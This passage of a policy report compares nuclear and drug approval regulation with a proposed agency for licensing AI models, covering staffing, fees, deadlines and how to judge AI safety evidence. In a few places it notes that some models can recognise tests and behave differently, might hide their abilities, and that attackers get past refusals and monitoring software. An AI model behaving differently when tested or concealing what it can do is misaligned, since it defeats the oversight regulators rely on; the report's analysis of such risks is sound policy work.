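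The NRC certified the design in January 2023 but left three matters open: the radiation shielding in part of the plant, possible leakage from a system for monitoring gases, and whether the steam generator's tubes could withstand oscillations in the water flow. The NRC had not accepted the company's method of predicting those oscillations. Any power company that wanted to build the reactor would have to settle all three matters. An agency can therefore approve most of a new design before every model is sound, if it lists the gaps and someone has to close them before the reactor runs.

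By then NuScale wanted to sell a version that produced 77 megawatts per reactor instead of 50. The National Academies warn that certification tends to freeze a design early, and NuScale had to apply again. The NRC accepted the new application in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, after about 22 months. Reviewers already knew the design and could reuse many of the tests and methods, so the shorter review is better evidence that familiarity helps than that the NRC can review something new quickly. The president's reform order didn't speed up the review, since it came out only days before the approval. A small AI developer with an unusual model should expect a review more like NuScale's slower first one.

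### Oklo's missing accidents

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build the Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho that would use liquid metal in sealed pipes to carry heat away from the core. The company thought the usual probabilistic method was unnecessarily complicated for such a small reactor. It proposed instead to analyse the worst accident it considered credible and show that even this would do little harm.

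That can be a sensible way to review a small reactor, since it has less radioactive material that could escape. But reviewers can accept one accident as the worst only if they can see how the company looked for others and why it ruled them out. NRC staff split the review into steps to settle this first, and spent more than a year asking Oklo about it. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application, citing significant gaps in Oklo's information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant mattered for safety.

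According to the National Academies, the NRC was prepared to evaluate an application based on Oklo's method. That weakens the claim, made by some advocates of nuclear power, that the denial proved the agency could not handle a new design. A fairer complaint is that the NRC accepted the application in June 2020 and then took a year and a half to deny it as incomplete. When Oklo later prepared to apply for a larger reactor, it had NRC staff check a draft of the first part. In July 2025 the company reported that the staff had found no significant gaps. An AI regulator could offer the same check on a developer's list of possible harms before the developer paid for the tests.

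### The NRC since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with proposed rules due in nine months and final rules in 18, by November 2026. The order also told the agency to shrink the ACRS to the legal minimum and focus it on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Core melting and boron dilution would both have qualified, but the ACRS found the boron problem in a design that looked fairly conventional. A committee that sees only issues others have already labelled novel would probably miss some problems like it.

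The order also called for a quicker route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. This could work well if the NRC can see the test data, but badly if it has to rely on that department's account of the results.

One large change, Part 53, was final and in force by July 2026. It is an optional set of rules for reactors of any type. Congress had asked for it in 2019, so the order was not the only reason for it. Its central requirement, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements*, resembles the older rule. The designer of a new reactor must still use analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or some combination of these to demonstrate that each required feature works, including when it interacts with the rest of the plant.

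The margins may be more vulnerable. A 2024 law requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, and Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, expect courts to interpret this as requiring a cost-benefit analysis. The NRC may then struggle to justify extra layers of protection unless it can estimate how much risk they remove. Yet Joslin and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic methods rely on operating records from water-cooled reactors, which provide little information about new designs. Regulators would therefore have the most trouble showing that a margin is worth its cost when they have little data, which is when they most need one.

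People disagree more about the agency's independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* calls this the first dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the administration is using a supposed AI arms race, and the electricity it requires, to justify political control of nuclear safety. They expect this to skew decisions about how much radiation the public should tolerate.

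Joslin and colleagues think that less independence need not lead to accidents. Presidents have always controlled the EPA directly, and it has still saved many lives. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but they warn that careless changes could make the public lose confidence in it. Their organisation, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), wants the NRC to be able to consult outsiders early in its rulemaking again.

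The AEC's history supports the critics on one point. Congress had told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it, and the agency tried to hide test results that threatened its programme. Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because of this conflict. The main AI bills of 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American industry. Requiring the regulator to publish unfavourable results by a fixed date would offer some protection.

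### What an AI safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators write them, and the safety analysis report that an American applicant sends to the NRC serves much the same purpose. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer could make. It could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model would not cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

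The developer with fifty break-in exercises might claim in its safety case that the model cannot get a moderately skilled criminal into a company's network, and offer the exercises as evidence. That claim requires a large step from what the model did in the exercises to what thousands of criminals could do with it over several months. For a reactor, a validated accident model supports the equivalent step. An AI developer would need a method for predicting from test results what would happen in untested conditions, and a record of how accurate the method's earlier predictions were.

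Even a simple prediction can be badly wrong without that record. Suppose the developer allows ten attempts at each of 50 exercises, and the model succeeds once on each of five exercises and never on the rest, a success rate of 1 per cent over 500 attempts. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt on every exercise, it would solve about 32 of the 50 when given a hundred attempts at each. If it has a 10 per cent chance on those five exercises and none on the rest, it would solve only five.

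An agency could find out which assumption works better by running the hundred attempts on older models. If the actual figures had been up to twice the predicted ones, it could double the developer's estimate and check whether the doubled figure was still acceptable. This is the same use of margin as in the cladding example. A developer could start collecting the data now.

Predicting real crime from a hundred attempts at an exercise is harder. The laws of physics are the same in a small rig and a power station, so engineers can work out which differences matter, though they sometimes get it wrong, as in Idaho. No comparable theory connects an exercise to an attack on a real company. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they can't work out from that when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

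People also deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards, unlike the faults that make a reactor's pipes break. In a probabilistic assessment, analysts might assume that a model's refusals fail one time in 100 and that the software monitoring it also misses one attack in 100. But an attacker who finds a way past both can use it every time and share it with others, so multiplying the two rates to estimate how often both fail would be meaningless. Unlike reactors, some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

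AI developers can test the actual product at full size, thousands of times, without hurting anyone, so the prototype route in the NRC's rule may suit them better than the route through analysis. The closest equivalent to a prototype plant would be a limited release with extra monitoring. But the roughly 20 approved partners who received OpenAI's Sol in June 2026 presumably included no criminals. A trial like that is good at revealing accidents but not deliberate misuse, unless the developer also pays skilled people to attack the model.

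### Reviewing before the models are sound

Someone who wants an approval agency for AI now can point out that nuclear regulators also licensed reactors before they had sound models. In 1957 the AEC suggested that a worst-case accident would happen once in 100,000 to a billion years of reactor operation, a figure that E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* calls a "guesstimate". The AEC was licensing large reactors a decade before LOFT tested the accident the agency worried about most. The first big probabilistic study appeared in 1975, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. A *Book Review* of a history by the NRC's historian, Tom Wellock, describes nuclear regulation as full of mistakes but gradually improving, mostly because regulators got better at measuring risk.

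This is a strong reason to think that review need not wait for a complete theory of AI risk. Reviewing real applications also helped improve the models. The ACRS (1974) told the AEC that reviewing manufacturers' accident models had helped it better understand the models' limits and the research still needed.

The reply is weaker as a reason to trust the agency's early approvals. No large pipe broke during the years when nobody could be sure the emergency cooling would work, so any weaknesses in it stayed hidden. The AEC also knew which assumptions were pessimistic, because less water and hotter fuel are always worse. An AI agency would know this for some questions. For example, it could assume that criminals will get past a model's refusals, use the best tools available and keep trying. Pessimistic assumptions are much harder to identify for a model that might be hiding what it can do.

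An AI agency could still copy the AEC's practice of reducing a plant's power when its safety margin was uncertain. It could approve a model for fewer customers, without access to certain tools, or only on the developer's own servers, and relax the limits as evidence came in. But somebody would have to produce that evidence. Between the mid-1960s and 1971, the AEC's annual spending on safety research for the reactors it was licensing fell from more than $30 million to about $23 million, partly because its leaders preferred to spend the money on a newer type of reactor. If Congress lets an agency approve AI models on provisional assumptions, it should also fund research to check those assumptions, with money the agency cannot spend on anything else.

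## How many reviewers and how much time a review takes

Reviewing an application for a new drug takes the FDA an average of 7,849 staff hours, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. That is nearly four years of one person's work. To decide within months, the agency has to split the work among a team of specialists, and it needs the money to keep them on staff.

### The FDA's staff and goal dates

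In the year to September 2025, the FDA received 75 applications for drugs with new active ingredients and for biological products such as vaccines. It also received 82 for new versions of known drugs, which take about 2,900 hours each to review. At 2,080 working hours a year, reviewing all 157 would take about 400 staff-years. But the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* puts the whole drug review programme at 5,153 staff-years, about 13 times as many.

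Much of the other work concerns drugs still in trials or already on sale. That year, companies sent the FDA more than 3,400 requests to change how they make approved drugs. Staff also advise companies on trial plans, write guidance and inspect factories. An estimate of an AI agency's size based only on the number of new models could therefore be far too low.

The Office of New Drugs, which employs the doctors and toxicologists, has the largest group of reviewers, at about 1,300 staff-years. Another office, with about 600 staff-years, includes the statisticians and the pharmacologists who study how the body handles a drug. Roughly 440 more staff-years go to checking drug quality and manufacturing.

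The FDA aims to meet its six-month goal for 90 per cent of priority applications and its ten-month goal for 90 per cent of standard ones. For new drugs and biological products submitted in the year to September 2024, it decided on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones on time, with four more standard ones still pending. The agency can meet its goal by refusing an application as well as by approving it. If a company sends in major new data during the review, the FDA can take three more months.

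In June 2025 Makary, then commissioner, announced a voucher that would cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. Companies qualified by serving one of five national priorities. They could submit data as it became ready, and a council of specialists from different fields reviewed the application. McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers but none after Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026) wrote in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had "quietly shelved" the program, but the health department maintains that the pilot continues. The FDA also appears to have paused its publication of refusal letters, which would deprive outsiders of their best evidence on what reviewers catch.

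A shorter deadline does not by itself reduce the work. 7,849 hours of work would occupy four to five people full-time for ten months. The FDA would need about 23 people to finish in two months and about 45 to finish in one. Unless it has spare staff, it has to take the extra people from other reviews.

### Pesticides and reactors

In the pesticide fee law, Congress set a fee and a decision time for each of more than 200 types of application. For a new active ingredient used on food crops, the fee is now over $1 million and the decision time is two to three years. The EPA and the company can agree on a later date, and the EPA counts a decision by that date as on time, so its on-time rate is a poor measure of how long companies wait.

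In May 2025 the EPA said that more than 12,000 pesticide reviews were well past their expected dates. It promised to move over 130 scientists and other specialists into its chemicals and pesticides office to help clear the backlog. Two months later, it announced plans to cut its total workforce by 23 per cent.

The NRC spends less than $1 billion a year, recovers more than 80 per cent of it through fees and oversees 94 commercial reactors, according to a column in Fierce Network. Its reviewers include nuclear engineers, earthquake specialists and experts in estimating risk. Unlike the FDA, it bills applicants for each hour of review. The standard rate in 2025 was $318 an hour. At that rate, the hours the FDA spends on a new drug would cost about $2.5 million. Applicants for advanced reactors now pay less than half that rate.

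Under hourly billing, a company pays for every question the reviewers have to ask, so it has a reason to submit a complete application and to complain about questions it thinks are unnecessary. When the president set the 18-month limit for new reactors in May 2025, he ordered the NRC to enforce it by capping the hourly fees it can recover. A review that exceeded the cap would cost the agency money, so managers might press reviewers to stop asking questions as the cap approached.

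NuScale's first review took about three and a half years, so the NRC will need more reviewers per application, simpler reviews or better-prepared applicants to meet the deadline when a design is unfamiliar. But the administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminating nearly 200 jobs. The Fierce Network columnist argues that this would save taxpayers little, since the industry funds most of the budget, and suspects that the aim is a weaker regulator. The administration justifies the cuts by saying that the NRC has been too averse to risk. With fewer staff and a shorter deadline, the NRC would struggle to examine new designs as closely as it does now.

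### What companies get for their fees

Before 1992 the FDA depended on taxes and often took more than two years to review a drug, which was part of what critics called the drug lag. Drug companies then agreed to pay fees if the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and committed to deadlines. The FDA and the industry renegotiate the terms every five years, and Congress writes them into law. American Action Forum's *Primer* credits these agreements with shorter and more predictable reviews.

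A company now pays $4.6 million to submit an application that includes clinical data, and about $417,000 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA sets the rates so that the annual fees bring in 80 per cent of the fee revenue. In 2025, fees covered 77 per cent of the drug review programme's $1.76 billion cost.

Critics say that relying on these fees makes the FDA serve the companies that pay them. The industry helps set the agency's goals and benefits from faster reviews. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, notes that the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees unless Congress renews the current law, which expires on 30 September 2027. The agency therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the industry as each renewal approaches. For the first ten years, the law also barred the FDA from spending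 fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money expanded the part of the agency that companies most wanted.

Defenders of the fees reply that no company can buy an approval. A company pays the same fee if the FDA refuses its drug, and the agency pools the fees, which it describes as "not a fee for service". Congress also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review before it can use the fees. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

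The defenders are more convincing about individual decisions than about priorities. According to preliminary figures, about a quarter of the priority applications from 2024 and a third of the standard ones were not approved in their first review, so the FDA evidently still refuses companies that pay its fees. But it refused half of new drugs the first time between 2000 and 2012. The rate may have fallen because companies prepared better applications after more meetings with the FDA, which the fees also pay for, or perhaps because the FDA became more lenient.

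Faster reviews have probably saved lives. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the fee law had added 140,000 to 310,000 years to patients' lives by giving them earlier access to drugs. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken away at most 56,000 years of life, even under an extreme assumption. The comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so it supports having fees and deadlines more strongly than it supports the current deadlines.

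An AI agency funded by fees would depend on far fewer companies than the FDA does. The FDA collects annual fees on nearly 2,800 products, but if five developers funded an AI agency equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A developer that postponed a model or threatened to move abroad could then endanger reviewers' jobs. Congress could reduce that leverage by charging each developer a fixed share of its revenue, whether or not it submitted a model that year, and by guaranteeing some public money. It could also exempt small developers. In 2025 waivers and exemptions reduced the FDA's application fees by about 43 per cent, mostly for drugs for rare diseases and first applications from small companies.

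### What deadlines do to quality

A deadline can speed up a review by making reviewers work harder or check less. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied new drugs the FDA had approved since the fee law took effect, and found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

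Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates were very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that they found no significant link after correcting them. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the main finding held. In 2012 Carpenter and other co-authors also counted safety alerts, and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Downing's study of later approvals found the same pattern.

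None of these studies can rule out that difficult drugs simply take longer. If reviewers settle the easy cases early, the drugs left near the deadline will be riskier however carefully they review them. Comparing these drugs with those approved just after the deadline would help, since the late ones took even longer and should be at least as difficult. But the FDA now misses so few deadlines that there are hardly any late drugs to compare.

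Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li avoided part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) by using calendar dates instead of legal deadlines. In several countries, approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Patients later suffered more serious side effects from the drugs approved in these surges, including more hospital stays and deaths. The pattern was strongest for the drugs regulators had hurried most.

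An approaching holiday does not make a drug more dangerous, so this is better evidence that rushing reviews causes harm. But it isn't an experiment, and officials may put off difficult cases until the end of the year, or companies may time their applications so that certain drugs are reviewed then. Side-effect reports also depend on how many people take a drug and how closely doctors watch them. Together, the studies make it likely that reviewers miss more when they rush, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much more.

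An AI agency could run an experiment to test whether its deadline makes reviewers miss dangerous abilities. It could pick some reviews at random, give them two more weeks, and later retest all the models with better methods. The agency could then compare how many dangerous abilities reviewers missed with and without the extra time. It should also avoid giving many reviews the same end date, especially one just before a holiday.

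### Losing staff and adding AI

Layoffs cut the FDA's workforce by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, according to *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (Crosscheck, 2026), although Congress blocked most of the budget cuts the administration proposed. Other employees took early retirement. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026. Its leadership has also been unstable. On 1 December, some analysts expected the FDA to go without a permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

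Even so, reviews mostly stayed on schedule. Of the 53 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2025, only two took more than 12 months after it accepted them for review. The agency had extended both reviews to examine new data, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which summarises an analysis by Endpoints News. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) also found that the FDA had met nearly all its goals for new products.

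One likely reason is that the administration spared most drug reviewers from the layoffs. The Office of New Drugs used only about 20 fewer staff-years in 2025 than in 2024, out of more than 1,300. That figure understates the departures because staff-years include paid leave, and someone who left near the end of the year still counts for most of a staff-year. Finished approvals also don't reflect how carefully reviewers worked or the longer waits some companies had for advice on their next trial. The FDA said in a report on generic animal drugs that staff departures and technical problems had left it without official performance data for the last three weeks of the financial year.

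The FDA was short of drug reviewers even though it had the money to hire more. It ended the 2025 financial year with $414 million in unspent drug fees, $117 million more than a year earlier. That year, it filled only 24 of the extra posts it had promised companies in return for their fees, down from 100 the year before. The administration had frozen most federal hiring in January 2025. An AI agency with its own fees could have the same problem unless Congress also let it hire during a freeze.

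Meanwhile, the FDA is trying to help each reviewer get more done. It has given staff an AI tool called Elsa, which summarises documents and drafts reports, and in December 2025 it announced plans for AI agents that help with reviews and inspections. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a 148 per cent rise in the agency's reported uses of AI between 2024 and 2025. Several of the officials in charge have since left.

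Turow writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that FDA officials estimated staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from applications, guidance and the agency's own files. If AI halved the gathering time, each reviewer could handle a third more applications. If AI did all the gathering and nobody had to check it, each could handle twice as many. Larger gains would require letting AI judge the evidence as well.

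In the spring of 2026, Steven Musser, an FDA official, warned that the agency's tools could not do this. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for the quality of the studies. Its answers could also change from one query to the next. Newer models may already be good at spotting weak studies, and the FDA could check by giving them old applications with known faults.

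An AI agency would have another difficulty, because the best tools for reading thousands of test transcripts come from the companies it regulates. It could use one developer's model to review another's, but the reviewing model would then come from a competitor. Running several models on the same transcripts and having people examine the disagreements would be safer, though the models might miss some of the same problems. Applicants will use AI too. Idaho National Laboratory announced in 2025 that it would use a Microsoft tool to draft safety reports for reactor licences. If drafting takes almost no effort, applications may grow faster than reviewers' ability to read them.

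### How many people an AI agency would need

Existing AI agencies are much smaller than the FDA. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot block them, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 people, but many of them worked on policy or on promoting AI rather than on testing the most capable models. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. At the FDA's average cost of $236,000 per staff-year, $10 million would pay about 42 people for a year. A House draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. At the same rate, that would pay for about 420 people if none of the money went to computing.

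The number of reviewers needed depends first on how often developers release new models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and followed it with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by mid-June. OpenAI began the limited launch of Sol in June and followed it with GPT-6 Astra by September. If each of the five leading developers submits a model every two months, the agency will receive 30 a year.

Suppose 20 people, who might include computer security specialists, biologists, machine-learning engineers and statisticians, spend three months on each submission. Each review then takes 20 × ¼ = 5 staff-years, about a third more than the FDA spends on a new drug, and 30 reviews take 150 staff-years. Nobody has run such an agency, so the number of reviewers, the time per review and the number of reviews are all guesses. The table shows the effect of changing each one while the other two stay the same.

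| Assumption | Staff-years of review per year |
|---|---|
| 30 submissions, 20 reviewers on each, three months | 150 |
| 20 submissions, if each developer releases a model every three months | 100 |
| 60 submissions, if ten developers need approval | 300 |
| 10 reviewers on each | 75 |
| 40 reviewers on each | 300 |
| One month for each review | 50 |
| Six months for each review | 300 |
| The lowest value of all three | 17 |
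| The highest value of all three | 1,200 |

The lowest and highest estimates are unlikely. At 17 staff-years, each model would get less than a quarter of the work that the FDA puts into a new drug. At 1,200 staff-years, each would get more than five times as much work as a new drug does, and most reviews would finish after the developer had a better model ready. A figure between 75 and 300 staff-years is more plausible, but $10 million a year would not pay for even 75.

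Three months is also a long time for developers that release a model every two months. They would always have at least one model waiting, so they would press for a limit closer to the 30 days in the president's June order. The agency could do the same five staff-years of work in one month by assigning 60 people to each model instead of 20. The yearly total would still be 150 staff-years, but the agency would have to assemble much larger teams at short notice.

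Submissions will also arrive unevenly. With 30 submissions a year and three months for each review, an average of seven or eight reviews would be under way at once. If submissions arrived at random, an agency with 150 reviewers, enough for seven full teams, would be short of staff almost half the time. With 200 reviewers it would be short about 14 per cent of the time, and with 240 about 4 per cent. Developers often release models within days of their rivals, so the real peaks would probably be higher.

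The agency would also need people to write standards, inspect evaluators' records, advise developers and watch for problems after release. The FDA's ratio of 13 staff-years to every one spent on new applications is too high for AI, because the FDA oversees thousands of products that stay on sale for decades. An AI agency with 200 reviewers and 200 other staff would cost about $95 million a year at the FDA's average cost per employee. That is close to the figure in the House draft and comes to $19 million for each of the five developers, which is less than 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold.

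These calculations hold only because there are few leading developers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few firms, since a regulator can keep track of them. If cheaper training let 50 companies build equally dangerous models, the same agency would need ten times as many reviewers, or a much quicker way to identify which models need a full review.

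### Work that carries over

Reviewers can build on earlier reviews. The FDA spends 2,922 hours on a new version of a known drug, 37 per cent of what it spends on a new active ingredient. When a company fixes the faults in a refused application, the FDA aims to decide within two months if the changes are small and within six if they are larger. The NRC reviewed NuScale's second reactor in about half the time it took to review the first.

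Many AI releases are updates to an earlier model. If 20 of the 30 submissions are updates and each update takes 37 per cent of the usual work, the yearly total falls from 150 staff-years to about 87. To achieve this saving, the agency would have to keep its test software and its notes on what each developer's models tend to do, and assign the same reviewers to each series of models where possible.

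Relying on this too much is risky because a few weeks of extra training can give an AI model a new ability, whereas a drug's new version contains the same active ingredient. The agency should therefore rerun the main tests for dangerous abilities on every submission and save effort elsewhere, such as in describing the developer's security or checking how its test software works. Rerunning automated tests takes mostly computing time, so it would use up little of the effort saved.

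### Pay and conflicts of interest

Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The FDA had a milder form of this hiring problem, and in 2016 Congress let it pay some scientists more than the usual limit, up to the president's salary of $400,000. An AI agency would need at least that freedom. If its average cost per person were double the FDA's, the 400-person agency would cost about $190 million a year instead of $95 million.

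Some people will accept lower pay for work they think important, especially if it lets them examine models that nobody outside the company has seen. Britain's institute hired senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it had just a few such posts to fill, and finding 200 qualified reviewers would be much harder. Testing methods also change every few months, so the agency should give its reviewers time for research to keep them from falling behind the companies' own testers.

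Many of the best candidates will come from the companies they would review, and some will hope to return. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases at the FDA. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This does not prove that they were lenient, since a company may also want to hire a strict reviewer who knows what the FDA looks for. But a reviewer who expects to apply for a job at one of only five companies has an obvious reason not to offend those companies.

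FDA staff generally may not own shares in drug companies, and an AI agency would need the same rule for shares in AI developers. The rule would be harder to apply to someone whose savings are in shares of a private company that restricts their sale. The agency could require new reviewers to sell their shares when they can, and keep them off any review that might affect the share price until then. It could also bar them from reviewing a former employer's models for two years. If 100 of its 200 reviewers came in equal numbers from the five developers, this bar would exclude only 20 reviewers from each review.

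A ban on joining a developer soon after leaving the agency would do more to remove the temptation, but it would put off good candidates. Congress could pay departing reviewers their salary for the six months or year that the ban lasted. If 30 people left each year and each was paid for a full year at the FDA's average cost per person, this would add about $7 million to the agency's annual budget.

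## Whether anyone can yet judge the adequacy of AI evaluations

An agency's reviewers can judge only the evidence that developers are able to produce, however many reviewers it hires. Outside reviewers have found some of the evidence in one leading developer's safety reports too weak for the conclusion drawn from it, so people can already recognise some inadequate testing. It is harder to tell when testing is adequate, because there is little record of how well test results predict what a model will do after release.

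### What a developer would have to submit

If the developer with the fifty break-in exercises improved its tests and asked an agency for permission to release the model, its application would need at least these parts for that one danger.

| Part of the dossier | What it would contain for the break-in exercises |
|---|---|
| Risk claim | The model cannot get a moderately skilled criminal into a company's network |
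| Threat | Who the criminal is, which companies are targets, and how much time, money and software the criminal has |
| Test plan | The plan agreed with the agency, and every later change to it |
| Exact model and safeguards | The version tested, and whether its refusals and monitoring software were on |
| Elicitation effort | Tools, attempts, computing budget, and the hours staff spent trying to improve the results |
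| Full transcripts | Every attempt, including those that crashed or that staff stopped early |
| Scoring code | The program that decided whether an attempt counted as a break-in |
| Human comparison groups | How novices and professionals did on the same exercises, with and without the model |
| Error estimates | The range of true success rates that fits the results, and how often the scoring was wrong |
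| Known gaps | Kinds of attack that nobody tested, such as tricking an employee over the telephone |

A safety case would explain how the evidence supports the claim. Fifty exercises on office networks might support a claim about ordinary criminals attacking small firms, but they provide little evidence about a foreign intelligence service attacking a power grid. If the developer sent only the scores, reviewers would have to guess which claim it was making.

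Reviewers need the scoring code because a small mistake in it can reverse a result. Suppose the code counts a break-in only if the model copies a particular file. A model that takes over the whole network without copying that file would score zero. Reviewers could find the mistake by reading the transcripts, but not from a table of scores.

The developer should report results for a version without refusals, and also results with the safeguards on, since these indicate how hard the safeguards are to get past.

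Comparing the model with people helps reviewers interpret its score. If the model solves 10 exercises and professional intruders solve 45, the model is well short of professional skill. This comparison doesn't measure how much the model would help a criminal, so some of the people should work with the model and others without it.

### What a clean test result can prove

If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests that its developer sends it, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model failed one time in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If people send the model a million such requests a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the model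 fails no more than once a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be if the developer wrote 30 requests and sent each one 100 times. A model that always refuses some requests and always complies with others has in effect been tested only 30 times, and it might comply with nearly one in ten of the requests that the developer didn't think of. The limit after 3,000 apparently clean trials also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, if the scoring program misses half of all failures.

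Attackers make the calculation even less reliable, because they choose their requests. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of working, has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Reviewers should treat the 0.1 per cent as an estimate for ordinary users and ask for separate evidence about attackers, such as how many hours skilled testers paid by the developer needed to get past the safeguards.

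Even without attackers, a high average score can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 2 to 4 per cent of the questions wrong on a single try, but an average of 14 per cent wrong when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the gap may be smaller on other material. But a developer that reported only single tries would make a safeguard's failure rate look several times lower than it is.

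Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Worst performance matters most for safeguards, which have to work every time. For a dangerous ability, best performance matters most because one success may be enough to cause harm, and current tests often fail to find the limit of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit without writing harder tasks.

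METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. This approach is reasonable, but it would fail for the first model to depart sharply from the trend, which is the one a regulator would most want to catch. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons for looking beyond the finished model.

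### A randomised trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a controlled trial of a safety claim is a study of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices then worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus.

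The models made no significant difference to how many people finished the core set of tasks. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

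The trial was too small for a developer to cite it as proof that its model is safe for novices to use. So few people finished that the results are compatible with the models having doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. Even if the models gave no help, a trial would need about 450 people, three times as many as this one had, for a four-in-five chance of ruling out a doubling.

The models were roughly eight months old when the results came out in February 2026, and developers had already released stronger ones. By December they were about a year and a half old. The trial is good evidence about models from mid-2025 but weak evidence about those on sale now.

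An agency could reduce the delay by running such a trial continuously. It would keep one laboratory open, recruit novices every month and add a group for each new model. Several models could share one internet-only comparison group, provided the tasks and the kind of people recruited stayed the same. Results on a new model might then arrive within a few months of its release, though probably not before it.

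### What outside reviewers have found

METR has come closest to reviewing whether an AI developer's evidence is adequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

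METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". The licensing board for the second Indian Point reactor made the same kind of judgement in 1971. Unlike the board, METR could not block a release, and Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR published its review in May. METR's method was also fairly similar to an agency's. METR assesses a report's major claims on three dimensions, starting with the adequacy of the information, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

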